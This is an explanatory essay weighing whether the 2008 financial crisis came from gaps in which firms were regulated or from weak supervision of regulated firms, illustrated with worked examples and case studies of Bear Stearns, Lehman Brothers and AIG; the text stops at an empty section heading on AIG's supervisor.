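# Was the 2008 Financial Crisis a Failure of the Regulatory Perimeter or of Supervision Inside It?

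## Two explanations of the crisis and how to tell them apart

The 2008 financial crisis began in 2007 with losses on American mortgages and led American and European governments to rescue their banks. Economists, officials and politicians have argued ever since about what the authorities got wrong. One explanation is that the danger built up in firms and contracts that bank regulation did not reach. On this view, the fault lay in the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms and activities that a body of regulation covers and those it does not. The other explanation is that officials mishandled the firms they already oversaw. Its supporters point out that many of the firms that failed or needed rescue were well inside the perimeter, and that some had government inspectors working in their offices.

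If the crisis happened because the regulatory perimeter left out too many firms, the remedy is to extend the law to more of them. But if officials supervised the regulated firms badly, extending the law would put more firms under the same poor supervision. Legislators face a similar choice when deciding which artificial intelligence developers a law should cover.

### From August 2007 to early 2009

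American house prices began to fall in 2006. In February and March 2007, more than 25 subprime lenders, firms that lent to home buyers with weak credit records, declared bankruptcy, according to *The U.S. Financial Crisis*, James McBride's chronology for the Council on Foreign Relations. The trouble spread to the wider money markets on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer value their subprime assets. This frightened investors who had been lending for days or weeks at a time. Ben Bernanke (2010), who chaired the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) through the crisis, testified that the American market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term IOUs backed by loans or securities, shrank by almost $200 billion that month.

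In September 2007 the British mortgage bank Northern Rock took an emergency loan from the Bank of England, and the following February the British government nationalised it. The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* dates the first of a series of subprime write-downs at Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, to 16 October 2007. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, lost most of its liquid assets within days, and its rival JPMorgan Chase bought it in a deal the Federal Reserve helped finance.

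The worst came in September 2008. On the 7th the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies Congress had sponsored to support the mortgage market. On the 15th the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), the country's largest insurer. Also on the 16th, shares in a money market fund, a type of fund savers treat much like a bank account, fell below the $1 that investors counted on. On the 21st Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent investment banks, got approval to become bank holding companies. As McBride explains, that meant accepting more regulation in return for better access to central bank loans. In effect, they moved inside the regulatory perimeter during the panic. On the 25th regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank,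 in the largest bank failure in American history.

In October 2008 the Treasury announced a plan to put $250 billion of public money into banks as capital, and nine large banks agreed to participate. Citigroup needed further aid in November, as did Bank of America in January 2009. In February regulators began "stress tests" to estimate how much more the 19 largest institutions would lose in a deep recession. They published the results in May and required ten of the 19 to raise a total of $75 billion.

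Christopher Cox, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told the official inquiry that both regulated and unregulated enterprises had proved susceptible, according to testimony reproduced on the website beSpacific. Because both kinds of firm failed, a list of failures cannot settle which explanation is right without an examination of how each firm failed.

### Running out of capital and running out of cash

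A bank, or any firm that works like one, borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. It can fail because it runs short of capital, the funding from its owners that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, or because it runs short of liquidity, the ability to meet payments as they fall due. It can run short of liquidity even when its assets exceed its debts. A hypothetical investment bank with assets of 100 illustrates both problems.

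| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | Overnight loans | 40 |
| Mortgage securities | 95 | Long-term debt | 57 |
| | | Capital | 3 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Suppose the mortgage securities lose value and total assets fall by 4%, to 96. The firm still owes 97, which is 1 more than its assets are worth. Its capital of 3 is gone, and it is insolvent.

Now suppose that the securities have kept their value, but the overnight lenders hear a rumour and all refuse to renew. The firm is solvent, with assets of 100 against debts of 97, but it must repay 40 today and has only 5 in cash. If nobody will lend it the other 35, it has to default or sell securities. Buyers who know it is desperate may pay only 90% of what the securities are worth, so it would have to sell securities worth about 38.9 to raise 35. The loss of 3.9 would exceed its capital of 3, so the shortage of cash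 would make a solvent firm insolvent. Bernanke pointed out that lenders therefore have a reason to join a run even when they know the rumour is false, because few firms can survive selling their assets at such prices.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, drawing on the official inquiry, reports that Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, so its equity was about 3% of its assets. It also had to renew between $50 billion and $70 billion of borrowing every night. By one measure, leverage (the ratio of assets to capital) reached 40 to 1 among the five big investment banks. But thin capital was not limited to firms outside bank regulation. Citigroup, a regulated commercial bank, had a ratio of 32 to 1.

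This fragility also explains how a fairly modest loss did so much damage. Bernanke distinguished the triggers of the crisis from the vulnerabilities that amplified them. Subprime mortgages outstanding came to a little over $1 trillion, and he noted that it is not unusual for world stock markets to gain or lose as much in a day as was lost on those loans up to 2010. Both accounts of the authorities' failure are meant to explain why the system could not absorb such a loss.

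### Shadow banking and its instruments

Shadow banking means funding long-term assets with short-term debt outside deposit-taking banks, without deposit insurance or routine access to central bank loans. Investment banks and many specialised vehicles did this. An ordinary bank faces the same mismatch between long loans and short borrowing, but since the 1930s American depositors have had insurance, and the Federal Reserve can lend to a bank that faces a run.

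Much of the short-term money came through repo, a loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a set price. The lender protects itself with a haircut, which means lending less than the security is worth. At a 10% haircut, the borrower gets 90 cents of cash for every $1 of securities. Lenders accept small haircuts in good times, so a given amount of capital supports more borrowing. When conditions worsen and lenders demand larger haircuts, borrowers have to sell assets to cover the difference, which pushes prices down and haircuts up again. According to Bernanke's figures, the repo debts of American securities dealers grew two and a half times in the four years before the crisis.

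Conduits were another channel. A conduit is a legally separate vehicle, usually set up by a bank, that sells short-term commercial paper and uses the money to buy assets. The assets do not appear on the bank's balance sheet, but the bank has often given a liquidity guarantee, a promise to lend to the conduit or buy its paper if investors stop buying it. When investors stopped in August 2007, the conduits' funding problem became the banks' problem.

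Two kinds of contract spread mortgage losses further. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of debts and divided into slices that take losses in a fixed order. In a pool worth 100, the bottom slice might bear the first 5 of losses and the slice above it the next 25. The top slice, the super-senior tranche, would then lose nothing until losses passed 30. Rating agencies rated such tranches AAA, and before the crisis banks treated them as almost risk-free. A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance, in that one party pays a fee and the other covers the loss if a named debt defaults. The seller collects fees for years and may have set little aside when the claims arrive.

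### The case that the perimeter was in the wrong place

Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023), in *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, describe the American banking perimeter as a bargain. A charter permits a firm to carry on the business of banking, and in exchange the firm accepts restrictions and continuing oversight. Firms outside the perimeter have neither the permission nor the restrictions, and they benefit if they can still offer services close to a bank's.

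Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, used this to make the strongest official case for the perimeter explanation. In *Causes of the Financial Crisis and the Case for Reform* (2010), he argues that the constraints on banks were heavy enough to push business towards firms with lower capital requirements and lighter regulation. Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, calls this tendency the boundary problem. The more effective regulation is inside the perimeter, the more profitable it is to operate outside. According to Geithner, the parallel system financed about $8 trillion of assets at its peak and was almost as large as traditional banking. It had thin capital and depended on lenders who could withdraw their money overnight. When they did, it suffered a classic bank run, but by fund managers rather than ordinary depositors.

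Geithner argued that officials lacked the legal authority to prevent this. The Federal Reserve could not set capital requirements for investment banks, AIG or the hundreds of finance companies that competed with banks to lend. The SEC could not set them for an investment bank's whole corporate group. No agency could act on the risks in markets that money market funds financed, or look across the system and stop business from migrating. He called this lack of authority over the parallel system "a principal cause of the crisis".

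Bernanke, testifying four months later, also gave more weight to gaps in the law than to regulators' failures to use the powers they had. He added that many shadow banks did not have to report their positions to anyone, so officials without authority over these firms also lacked data that might have alarmed them. No American agency was responsible for limiting risk to the system as a whole, as opposed to risk at one firm or in one market.

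Both men had an interest in this account. Geithner had led the New York Fed, the branch of the Federal Reserve that oversaw Citigroup, and he testified while Congress was considering a bill to give regulators the powers he said they lacked. But neither blamed the crisis entirely on missing powers. Geithner conceded that in many cases regulators had authority and used it too late or too weakly. Bernanke listed such cases at the Federal Reserve, and at the hearing he called its failure to crack down on predatory lending its "most severe failure" (Barr, 2010, *Bernanke rues Fed's subprime failure*, Fortune).

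### The case that officials had power and left it unused

Congress appointed the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish the causes of the crisis, and the commission's majority published its report in January 2011. The six Democrats formed the majority, and the four Republicans dissented (KUNC, *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes*, 2011). People on both sides of the perimeter argument can cite the report because the majority asserted both explanations within two paragraphs. They wrote that deregulation and reliance on self-regulation had opened gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and of derivatives traded privately, off exchanges. They then rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the system: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it."

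The majority gave three examples. The SEC could have required more capital at the big investment banks. The New York Fed and other regulators could have reined in Citigroup. Policymakers could have stopped the flow of bad mortgages into securities, and the majority singled out the Federal Reserve because it alone had the power to set prudent mortgage lending standards. Supervisors also kept rating troubled institutions as sound, in many cases until just before they collapsed. The majority added that an agency that lacked authority could have asked Congress for it.

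The two views are compatible, since regulators can lack some powers and fail to use others, even over the same firm. An independent mortgage company was outside the perimeter for capital, which no federal supervisor watched, but the Federal Reserve could have written lending standards that bound it. In these conclusions, the majority did not say how much of the damage came from each failure. They also contradict Geithner on one of their examples. He said the SEC had no legal authority to set capital for an investment bank's whole group, while they said it could have required more capital. Bernanke's description lies between the two, since he said the SEC did oversee the groups, but through a voluntary arrangement that lacked the force of a statutory regime.

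Other critics go further and deny that the gaps mattered much. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that campaigns against financial regulation, argues that finance was among the most heavily regulated industries in the country. The budgets of the federal financial regulators other than the SEC rose from about $2 billion in 2000 to almost $2.3 billion in 2008, the SEC's rose from $357 million to $629 million, and staff numbers held steady at close to 16,000. Bank regulators had on-site examiners and monitored the banks' derivatives, and a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, oversaw even AIG's credit default swaps.

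Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A budget measures how much regulation took place but not which firms it covered; bank regulators could have doubled their staff without assigning any more officials to hedge funds. Heritage also notes that interest rate and foreign exchange swaps at large banks, all overseen by bank regulators, made up more than 80% of the private derivatives market. But Bernanke testified that those types of contract caused few reported failures. The damage came from credit derivatives, most of all at AIG, where he described oversight of the unit that sold them as extremely limited in practice. Heritage's argument is stronger when it concerns firms that failed even though officials watched them closely.

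People who agree on that part draw opposite lessons from it. The Commission's majority wanted supervisors with more will and independence. The Heritage Foundation sees no reason to think officials judge risk better than markets do, and it expects little benefit from giving them more to supervise.

### Rules and supervision

When a firm fails inside the regulatory perimeter, the fault in its regulation may lie in the rules, the supervision, or both. Rules are binding general requirements, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets. Supervision is the continuing scrutiny of individual firms by officials who have access to inside information and discretion to demand changes that no rule spells out. The officials who inspect a firm are called examiners, and at the largest banks they often work on site permanently.

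Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), explains why banking needs both rules and supervision. Most regulators can measure what they want to limit, such as emissions from a chimney, but nobody can directly measure how likely a bank is to fail. Regulators therefore set requirements for proxies such as capital and liquidity, and a bank can meet these while its risk of failure grows. Outsiders also cannot easily see into a bank's balance sheet, and a new product can grow very fast. So the law lets supervisors look inside banks and object to practices that undermine the purpose of a rule without breaking it. Most of what supervisors tell a bank has no legal force, though banks usually comply. Since 1966, American agencies have been able to back it with orders to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices.

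A capital rule can fail even when every bank obeys it, because its risk weights can be wrong. A risk weight is the share of an asset's value that counts when calculating required capital. Suppose a bank must hold capital of 8% of its weighted assets. A loan of 100 with a weight of 100% then requires 8 of capital, while a security of 100 with a weight of 20% requires 1.6. If the security is really as risky as the loan, the rules have failed, because the bank can legally hold five times as much of it on the same capital. The same bank can suffer a failure of supervision in the same year if an examiner notices its large holding of these securities, understands what a fall in their price would do, and does nothing.

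Tarullo reports "a fair degree of consensus" that inadequate and outdated rules were the main regulatory fault in 2008. He adds that supervisory failures "undoubtedly played a role", as did the banks' own massive failures of risk management. Tarullo sat on the Federal Reserve's board after the crisis, so his reading of opinion is informed, but he gives it in a footnote to an article about later bank failures and cites no survey. If he is right, the largest regulatory fault may be one that neither a wider perimeter nor more determined examiners would have fixed, which complicates the usual two-sided argument.

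Weak rules can reflect regulators' failure to use powers they already have. Bernanke classed weak capital standards, notably for the assets that banks hold for trading, as an ineffective use of existing authority. The officials who wrote those standards were the ones who failed to act, and an examiner at a particular bank could only partly make up for that failure.

### Four questions for every case

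Four questions separate these possibilities when one looks at a particular firm.

1. Did any authority have legal power over the activity? A clear "no" supports the perimeter explanation. The question has to be about the activity, because a supervised group can contain a business that nobody effectively oversees. It also has to allow for power that was partial. A law of 1999, for instance, required the Federal Reserve to defer as far as possible to other agencies on the banks and securities firms inside the groups it supervised.

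2. Did it know of the risk? Officials with no right to the data are in a different position from officials who could have asked and did not, or who had the figures and misread them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that policymakers believed the financial system had spread its risks widely when it had in fact concentrated them.

3. Did the rules permit the risk? If the firm met its capital and liquidity requirements until shortly before it failed, the requirements were too weak or measured the wrong thing. Bringing more firms under the same requirements would not have helped much.

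4. Did it use its discretion? Supervisors can object to a practice that the rules allow. If they knew of a danger and could have demanded a change, their failure to do so counts against supervision, even where the rules were also at fault.

The last question is the easiest to answer unfairly. Supervisors' duty to keep banks safe is so general that, as Tarullo observes, one can blame them at least in part for almost any bank failure. A fair criticism must identify something they could have demanded at a time when they had reason to and the firm still had time to comply.

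## Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers: investment banks under voluntary supervision

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers are the best evidence that the regulatory perimeter was in the wrong place. Both operated like banks but lacked a bank's protection against runs.

The SEC supervised both firms through a voluntary programme for the big independent investment banks, which it had run since 2004. How much of the blame belongs to the regulatory perimeter depends on what officials could do under that programme and what they did.

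### Borrowing overnight against mortgage securities

An investment bank could pay for mortgage securities almost entirely with repo loans that it renewed every day. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) cites an estimate that securities dealers funded about half of their holdings through repo. Much of the cash came from money market funds, and about 90% of those funds' repo loans came due overnight or within a few days.

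The weak point was the haircut, which is 1 − F/C, where C is the market value of the collateral and F is the loan. At a haircut of 2%, a bank can borrow 98 against securities worth 100 and puts in 2 of its own money. If the lender asks for 20% the next morning, the bank can borrow only 80 against the same securities and must find 18 at once. If it has no spare cash, it has to sell 90 of the securities, because its 2 can support only 10 at the new haircut. If it sells them for about 2.2% less than they were worth, it loses the 2 as well.

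| Haircut | Cash raised on 100 of securities | Own money needed | Securities that 2 of own money can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 40 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 4 |

American law made these loans attractive. Most creditors of a bankrupt firm have to wait for the court, but since the 1980s a repo lender has been able to sell the collateral immediately. Gorton and Metrick (2010), in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, call this exemption crucial to the growth of repo. They argue that other legal changes favoured money market funds, which drew savings away from banks, and securitisation, which moved loans off banks' balance sheets. So the perimeter explanation does not depend on legislators having overlooked shadow banking, since some of their decisions helped it grow. Two years after the crisis, Gorton and Metrick still described it as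 "largely unregulated".

### How big was shadow banking?

Geithner's estimate of about $8 trillion at the peak, almost as much as traditional banking, is hard to check because the figures can count the same dollar several times. In an example from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a money market fund lends $1 to one dealer, which lends it to a second dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund. The three repo loans total $3, and the Federal Reserve's statistics on dealers' borrowing would show $2, but only $1 has entered the system from outside.

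At the end of 2007, the Federal Reserve's figures showed about $4.1 trillion of repo borrowing by its main dealers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count $1.1 trillion from money market funds and securities lenders (institutions that lend out shares and bonds, receive cash as collateral and invest it), which they think is more than half of the repo money that came from outside the dealers. Shadow banking was still very large by other measures. In mid-2007, investors held $5.2 trillion of securities backed by mortgages and other loans but not by a government agency, and money market funds had assets of about $2.5 trillion.

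### Did the lenders run?

Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, describe the panic of 2007–2008 as a run on the repo market. They tracked credit spreads on hundreds of securitised bonds and haircuts on repos between dealers. In 2007 the average haircut on corporate debt and securitised products was often zero, but in the crisis it passed 50% for several categories. In the working-paper version, Gorton and Metrick conclude that falling asset values and rising haircuts left the American banking system "effectively insolvent for the first time since the Great Depression".

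ICMA, a trade association for the bond and repo markets, says the calibration of their model has fundamental flaws. ICMA has an interest in the matter, since the research led to proposals for a compulsory minimum haircut. Krishnamurthy and colleagues raise a more serious problem, that haircuts do not measure how much lending has stopped. They measured the lending directly, using about 16,000 repos from the filings of the 20 largest money market fund families and survey data on securities lenders.

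They found a real run on risky collateral. Repo loans from these lenders against private asset-backed securities fell from $196 billion before the crisis to about $14 billion in early 2009. But the $196 billion had funded only about 4% of such securities. Total short-term funding for these securities shrank by $1.4 trillion, and repo accounted for about 13% of that. Asset-backed commercial paper fell by more than three times as much as repo, and its fall hit commercial banks that had guaranteed the paper. Haircuts in this part of the repo market rose only from about 3–4% to 5–7%, but many lenders stopped accepting the collateral, which for the borrower amounts to a haircut of 100%.

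Krishnamurthy and colleagues find that the contraction in repo hit a few dealers hardest. Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup had each borrowed close to half of their money-fund repo against private collateral, and the dealers most dependent on such loans later borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. The researchers had no data on the volume of repo between dealers, or between dealers and hedge funds, where Gorton and Metrick found very large haircuts. As far as they know, regulators have none either. How far the run spread is therefore still disputed, but repo was probably not the main way shadow banking as a whole lost its funding.

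The haircut explanation doesn't quite fit Bear Stearns, because its lenders were avoiding the firm itself, not just bad collateral. Cox, then the SEC's chairman, testified in April 2008 that they had refused to lend even against agency securities worth more than the loan. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that money market funds were avoiding bad collateral rather than particular borrowers, but their comparison of borrowers before and after Lehman's bankruptcy necessarily leaves out Bear and Lehman.

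Even a lender with good collateral could have reasons to stop lending. Under the usual arrangement, a clearing bank returned the lender's cash every morning and set up the loan again in the evening. Nobody was sure what would happen to the collateral if the borrower failed during the day. A money market fund, which stood to earn only one night's interest, might also get stuck with long-term securities that SEC rules restricted it from holding.

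Lehman's failure hurt the money market funds themselves. The Reserve Primary Fund, whose shares fell below $1 on 16 September 2008, had bought Lehman's short-term debt. Such a fund has no capital to absorb a loss and no deposit insurance. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $100 of assets, and loses $1. If half the investors take out $1 a share before the fund recognises the loss, the other half are left with $49 for 50 shares, or 98 cents each. Investors therefore have a reason to leave first. From September to December 2008, investors withdrew $234 billion from taxable funds that could buy private debt and put $489 billion into those that bought government debt, according to industry data that Krishnamurthy and colleagues report. The SEC regulated all of these funds, so they were outside the perimeter only in the sense that they lacked a bank's insurance and capital, which mattered in a run.

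### The SEC's voluntary programme

Before 2004 the SEC regulated the investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities for customers and for the firm, but not the groups that owned them. Its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme extended supervision to the whole group. A broker-dealer joined by applying for an exemption from the standard capital rule, and its parent agreed to SEC supervision in return.

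Firms had two reasons to accept voluntary supervision, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The exemption let them calculate capital with their own mathematical models, which generally gave a more favourable result. The European Union had also threatened to restrict American securities firms that could not show that a US regulator supervised the whole group. Bear, Lehman, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all joined.

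The SEC copied much of the programme from the Federal Reserve's oversight of bank groups. Each firm had to calculate its capital under the international Basel standards and report to the SEC if that capital was likely to fall below 10% of risk-weighted assets. It had to keep records of its risk controls, file regular reports and open its books to inspectors. It also needed enough cash and liquid securities to survive for a year without unsecured borrowing. This meant at least $10 billion for most of the firms and $5 billion for Bear, the smallest.

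SEC officials set the liquidity test on the assumption that a firm with good collateral could always get a repo loan, perhaps on worse terms. Bear's managers were less confident. In November 2006 they began arranging committed secured loans in advance and tested their cash over 60 days instead of a year.

About 25 people ran the programme. Thirteen monitored the firms in teams of three, mostly through meetings and the firms' filings, and seven were inspectors. In March 2007 Cox moved inspections of the groups to the division that ran the programme. By mid-September 2008 the division had not completed any.

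### What the officials knew about Bear Stearns

The SEC Office of Inspector General published its audit on 25 September 2008, ten days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. It found that, by Bear's own figures, the firm had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, including in its last week. SEC officials had known for years about most of the firm's weaknesses. Before Bear joined in 2005, they knew that its mortgage holdings were growing and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its leverage was high, that it had too few risk managers, that some of them lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that the risk managers sat close enough to the traders to raise doubts about their independence.

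According to the auditors, SEC officials made no effort to limit Bear's mortgage holdings or reduce its leverage. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, found no sign that anyone had required Bear, or even pressed it informally, to raise new capital before March 2008. He thought the officials behaved as though they had no mandate to do so while Bear's Basel capital ratio stayed above 10%. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms, including Bear, for voluntary supervision before its inspectors finished checking them.

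The auditors cautioned that they had not shown that any of this caused the collapse. The SEC division that ran the programme rejected most of the analysis, complaining in comments printed with the audit that the auditors relied on informal staff notes and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part. Its better argument was that it had applied the same international standards as bank regulators, more strictly than they required, and that the standards were too weak for the crisis that followed. This is a reasonable defence of the capital ratio, but it does not explain why officials who had noticed the mortgage holdings did nothing about them. The Basel standards themselves told supervisors to demand more than the minimum capital from a firm with unusual risks.

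Cox closed the programme the next day. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes his explanation that "voluntary regulation does not work". He had told the auditors that Congress never gave any agency explicit authority over these groups, and that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the start. By then the programme also had almost no firms left to supervise, because Bank of America was buying Merrill, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were moving under Federal Reserve supervision.

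### The claim that leverage jumped from 12 to over 30

Many people blame the 2004 rule itself. They believe that the SEC abolished a 12-to-1 limit on investment banks' leverage and that the firms promptly borrowed 30 times their capital or more. Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division responsible for broker-dealers, gave this view authority when he made a similar argument in August 2008.

The account compares two different ratios. The old limit capped a broker-dealer subsidiary's debts relative to its net capital, a narrow measure of liquid resources. Bear's 33 to 1 was the whole group's total assets divided by shareholders' equity. The SEC had not limited that ratio before 2004, so the new rule could not have removed such a limit.

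The big firms' broker-dealers had not been using the old limit either. The SEC's staff pointed out that since 1975 a broker-dealer could choose another test, which required net capital of at least 2% of certain sums, mainly what customers owed it. All of the investment banks in the programme had chosen that test. The staff were defending their own rule, but the SEC Office of Inspector General, which was criticising them, also describes the earlier requirements as a choice between two tests, the first with a limit of 15 to 1.

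The 2004 rule still deserves some criticism. It relaxed the way the subsidiaries calculated their capital. And when the SEC gained oversight of the groups, it set no limit on their leverage, although bank regulators had one for banks. The SEC's mistake, however, was failing to impose a limit on firms it already oversaw, rather than abolishing an existing one.

### Power, knowledge, rules and discretion

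The SEC's chairman and staff disagreed, in the same document, about whether the agency had power over the risk. Cox, the chairman, said it had no explicit statutory authority, while the staff said they had always believed they could order a group to raise capital, shrink or sell assets. This partly explains why Geithner and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed on the point. The SEC's power rested on consent, and a firm that disliked an order could leave voluntary supervision. But a firm that left would lose its favourable capital treatment and risk trouble in Europe, which gave the SEC some bargaining power. The SEC apparently never tried to use that power with Bear.

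The other three answers are clearer. Officials knew about the mortgage holdings and the leverage, though they could not see the repo market as a whole. The rules permitted Bear's position, and officials did not use their discretion when it could have helped. Bear's shares closed as high as $158 in April 2007, and in June two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of subprime losses. The collapse would have given a supervisor good reason to ask for new capital that summer, and Bear would have had about nine months to raise it.

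More cash alone would not have been enough. Bear increased its liquid assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times what the SEC required. But its overnight borrowing was more than twice its liquid assets, and Bear could not borrow directly from the Federal Reserve. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to it on 14 March, the money had to go through JPMorgan.

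Lehman is a harder case for the perimeter explanation, because officials closed some of these gaps before it failed. After Bear's collapse, the SEC made the remaining firms hold more liquid assets, pressed them to borrow for longer periods, and invited New York Fed examiners to review their funding. The Federal Reserve also began lending Treasury securities to dealers against riskier collateral. Lehman still went bankrupt in September. More liquidity could give it time, but could not replace the capital it should have raised while investors were still willing to provide it.

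If Congress had put both firms under the Federal Reserve in 2004, they would have gained a supervisor with legal authority and a more dependable source of emergency loans. But their capital would not have been measured much more strictly, since the SEC had taken its 10% standard from the Federal Reserve. Citigroup, which was already under the Federal Reserve, was about as highly leveraged as Bear.

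## AIG: unregulated derivatives inside a supervised group

AIG was mainly an insurance company, with more than $1 trillion of assets and 76 million customers. Most of the trouble came from a subsidiary with about a tenth of those assets, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. No American law regulated the swaps. But the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had supervised the whole AIG group since 2000, so both explanations of the crisis could apply to AIG.

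### Selling protection on the safest slice

The *June Oversight Report* (2010) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bank rescue fund, traces AIG's credit default swap business to a first swap in 1998. By 2007 AIG Financial Products had sold protection on $527 billion of debt. In 2004 it had begun selling the swaps that ruined it, which covered CDOs built from mortgage bonds and similar securities. These 125 contracts, out of roughly 44,000, made up about 3% of the unit's derivatives by face value but caused over 90% of its losses.

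These swaps covered super-senior tranches, which ranked above slices that were rated AAA. AIG guaranteed everything the unit sold. AIG had held a AAA rating since 1983, and buyers accepted easier collateral terms from it than they would have from a weaker seller.

AIG's managers thought a payout, much like a natural catastrophe, was too remote to plan for. They took no capital charge when they sold a swap, and no rule required one. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told investors he could not see a realistic scenario of "us losing $1 in any of those transactions". The Congressional Oversight Panel finds this odd, since AIG's customers evidently saw enough risk to pay someone to take it.

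Cassano was talking about defaults, and he was nearly right about them. But the contracts also required AIG to post cash collateral if the insured securities lost market value, and AIG's model did not account for that.

### One contract, from fee to collateral call

This example uses invented figures and simplified terms. A bank owns a super-senior tranche with a face value of $1 billion and buys a swap from AIG to protect all of it, so the swap's notional amount, N, is $1 billion. The bank pays AIG 0.1% of that a year, or $1 million. If the tranche loses value, AIG must deposit collateral with the bank equal to N − V − T, where V is the tranche's market value and T is a threshold. If the result is negative, AIG owes no collateral. The threshold is $50 million while AIG has a high credit rating and zero once it loses that rating.

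| Event | Market value ($m) | Fall in value ($m) | Threshold ($m) | Total collateral due ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG sells the swap | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Price slips 4% | 960 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Price is down 20% | 800 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Price is down 40% | 600 | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| Agencies downgrade AIG | 600 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

By the last row, AIG has handed over cash equal to 400 years of fees, although the tranche has not missed a payment. The bank must return the cash if the price recovers, but AIG may have run out of money by then.

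The real portfolio followed much the same pattern. By the end of September 2008, AIG had posted $32 billion of collateral on $72 billion of these swaps, or 44%. It recorded its first loss from an actual default, of $15 million, only in the last quarter of that year.

The first collateral calls came in the summer of 2007. AIG argued that market prices were temporarily too low, and for a while it could negotiate. Negotiating became harder when the rating agencies downgraded the CDOs and other large holders, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, reported big losses. AIG wrote down its swaps by more than $11 billion for 2007, about twice what the unit had earned since 1994. The write-downs hurt AIG's credit rating, and each downgrade entitled customers to more collateral. All three big agencies downgraded it on 15 September 2008, the day Lehman failed. In the same weeks, firms that had borrowed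 securities from AIG's life insurers demanded back about $24 billion of cash collateral, much of which AIG had invested in mortgage securities that were now hard to sell. Government support began with an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve and eventually reached $182 billion.

In December 2005 the AIG unit decided to stop selling swaps on subprime CDOs because mortgage lending standards were slipping. But it kept the swaps it had already sold and barely hedged them. Managers of some of the CDOs could replace the bonds in the pool, so newer and worse mortgages got into contracts that AIG had signed earlier.

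### What the 2000 Act excluded

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted credit default swaps from regulation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission says the Act banned federal and state regulation of privately traded derivatives, and calls it "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis.

Such contracts might otherwise have belonged under state insurance law. *New York Insurance Chief Dinallo's U.S. Senate Testimony on AIG* (2009) explains that AIG Financial Products was not a licensed insurer and that no state regulated it. Dinallo said the unit had sold a form of insurance with far less capital than a regulated insurer would have needed.

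The exemption also left collateral to private bargaining. Nobody required AIG to post any at the outset, when it would have been cheap, and the terms its customers accepted let AIG put off most of the cost until it was already in trouble. The authorities also lacked a full record of which firms had sold which derivatives to whom. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the New York Fed was still asking about the exposures from Lehman's derivatives a month before Lehman collapsed.

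The Act exempted the contracts but not the companies that sold them. Large banks also traded swaps, and bank examiners could review those positions when they examined the bank. Whether anyone could review AIG's swaps in the same way depended on who supervised the group.

### Swaps that lowered European banks' capital requirements

At the end of 2007, $379 billion of AIG's credit default swaps, or 72%, had been sold mainly to European banks so that they could hold less capital under Basel I, the international capital standards of 1988. These swaps covered pools of corporate loans and home mortgages, and were not bets on American subprime mortgages.

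The Congressional Oversight Panel gives the example of a bank with $1 billion of loans, which might need $80 million of capital, or 8%. The bank splits the loans so that a junior slice of $80 million takes the first losses, and buys a swap from AIG to protect the other $920 million. Those $920 million of loans would otherwise require $73.6 million of capital, but the bank can now treat them as a claim on the swap's seller. Basel I gave claims on banks in developed countries a risk weight of only 20%, so the requirement falls to about $14.7 million.

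AIG could offer this because it owned a bank. Banque AIG, a subsidiary regulated as a bank in France, sold the swaps and passed all of the risk to AIG Financial Products through matching contracts. The European banks got the low risk weight for dealing with a regulated bank, while the risk ended up in a unit that had no capital requirement for it. If all $379 billion had carried the full risk weight before the swaps, the same arithmetic gives a capital saving of about $24 billion. The true saving must have been smaller, because Basel I already gave home mortgages a lower weight.

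These swaps did not bring AIG down. In mid-September 2008 it had posted less than $500 million of collateral on them. But because of them, officials at the New York Fed feared that an AIG bankruptcy would leave the European banks short of capital. So the rules for regulated banks explain most of the size of AIG's swap business but very little of its losses. The rules affected the mortgage swaps less directly, through the low capital that banks needed for super-senior tranches.

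### A savings bank regulator in charge of a global insurer

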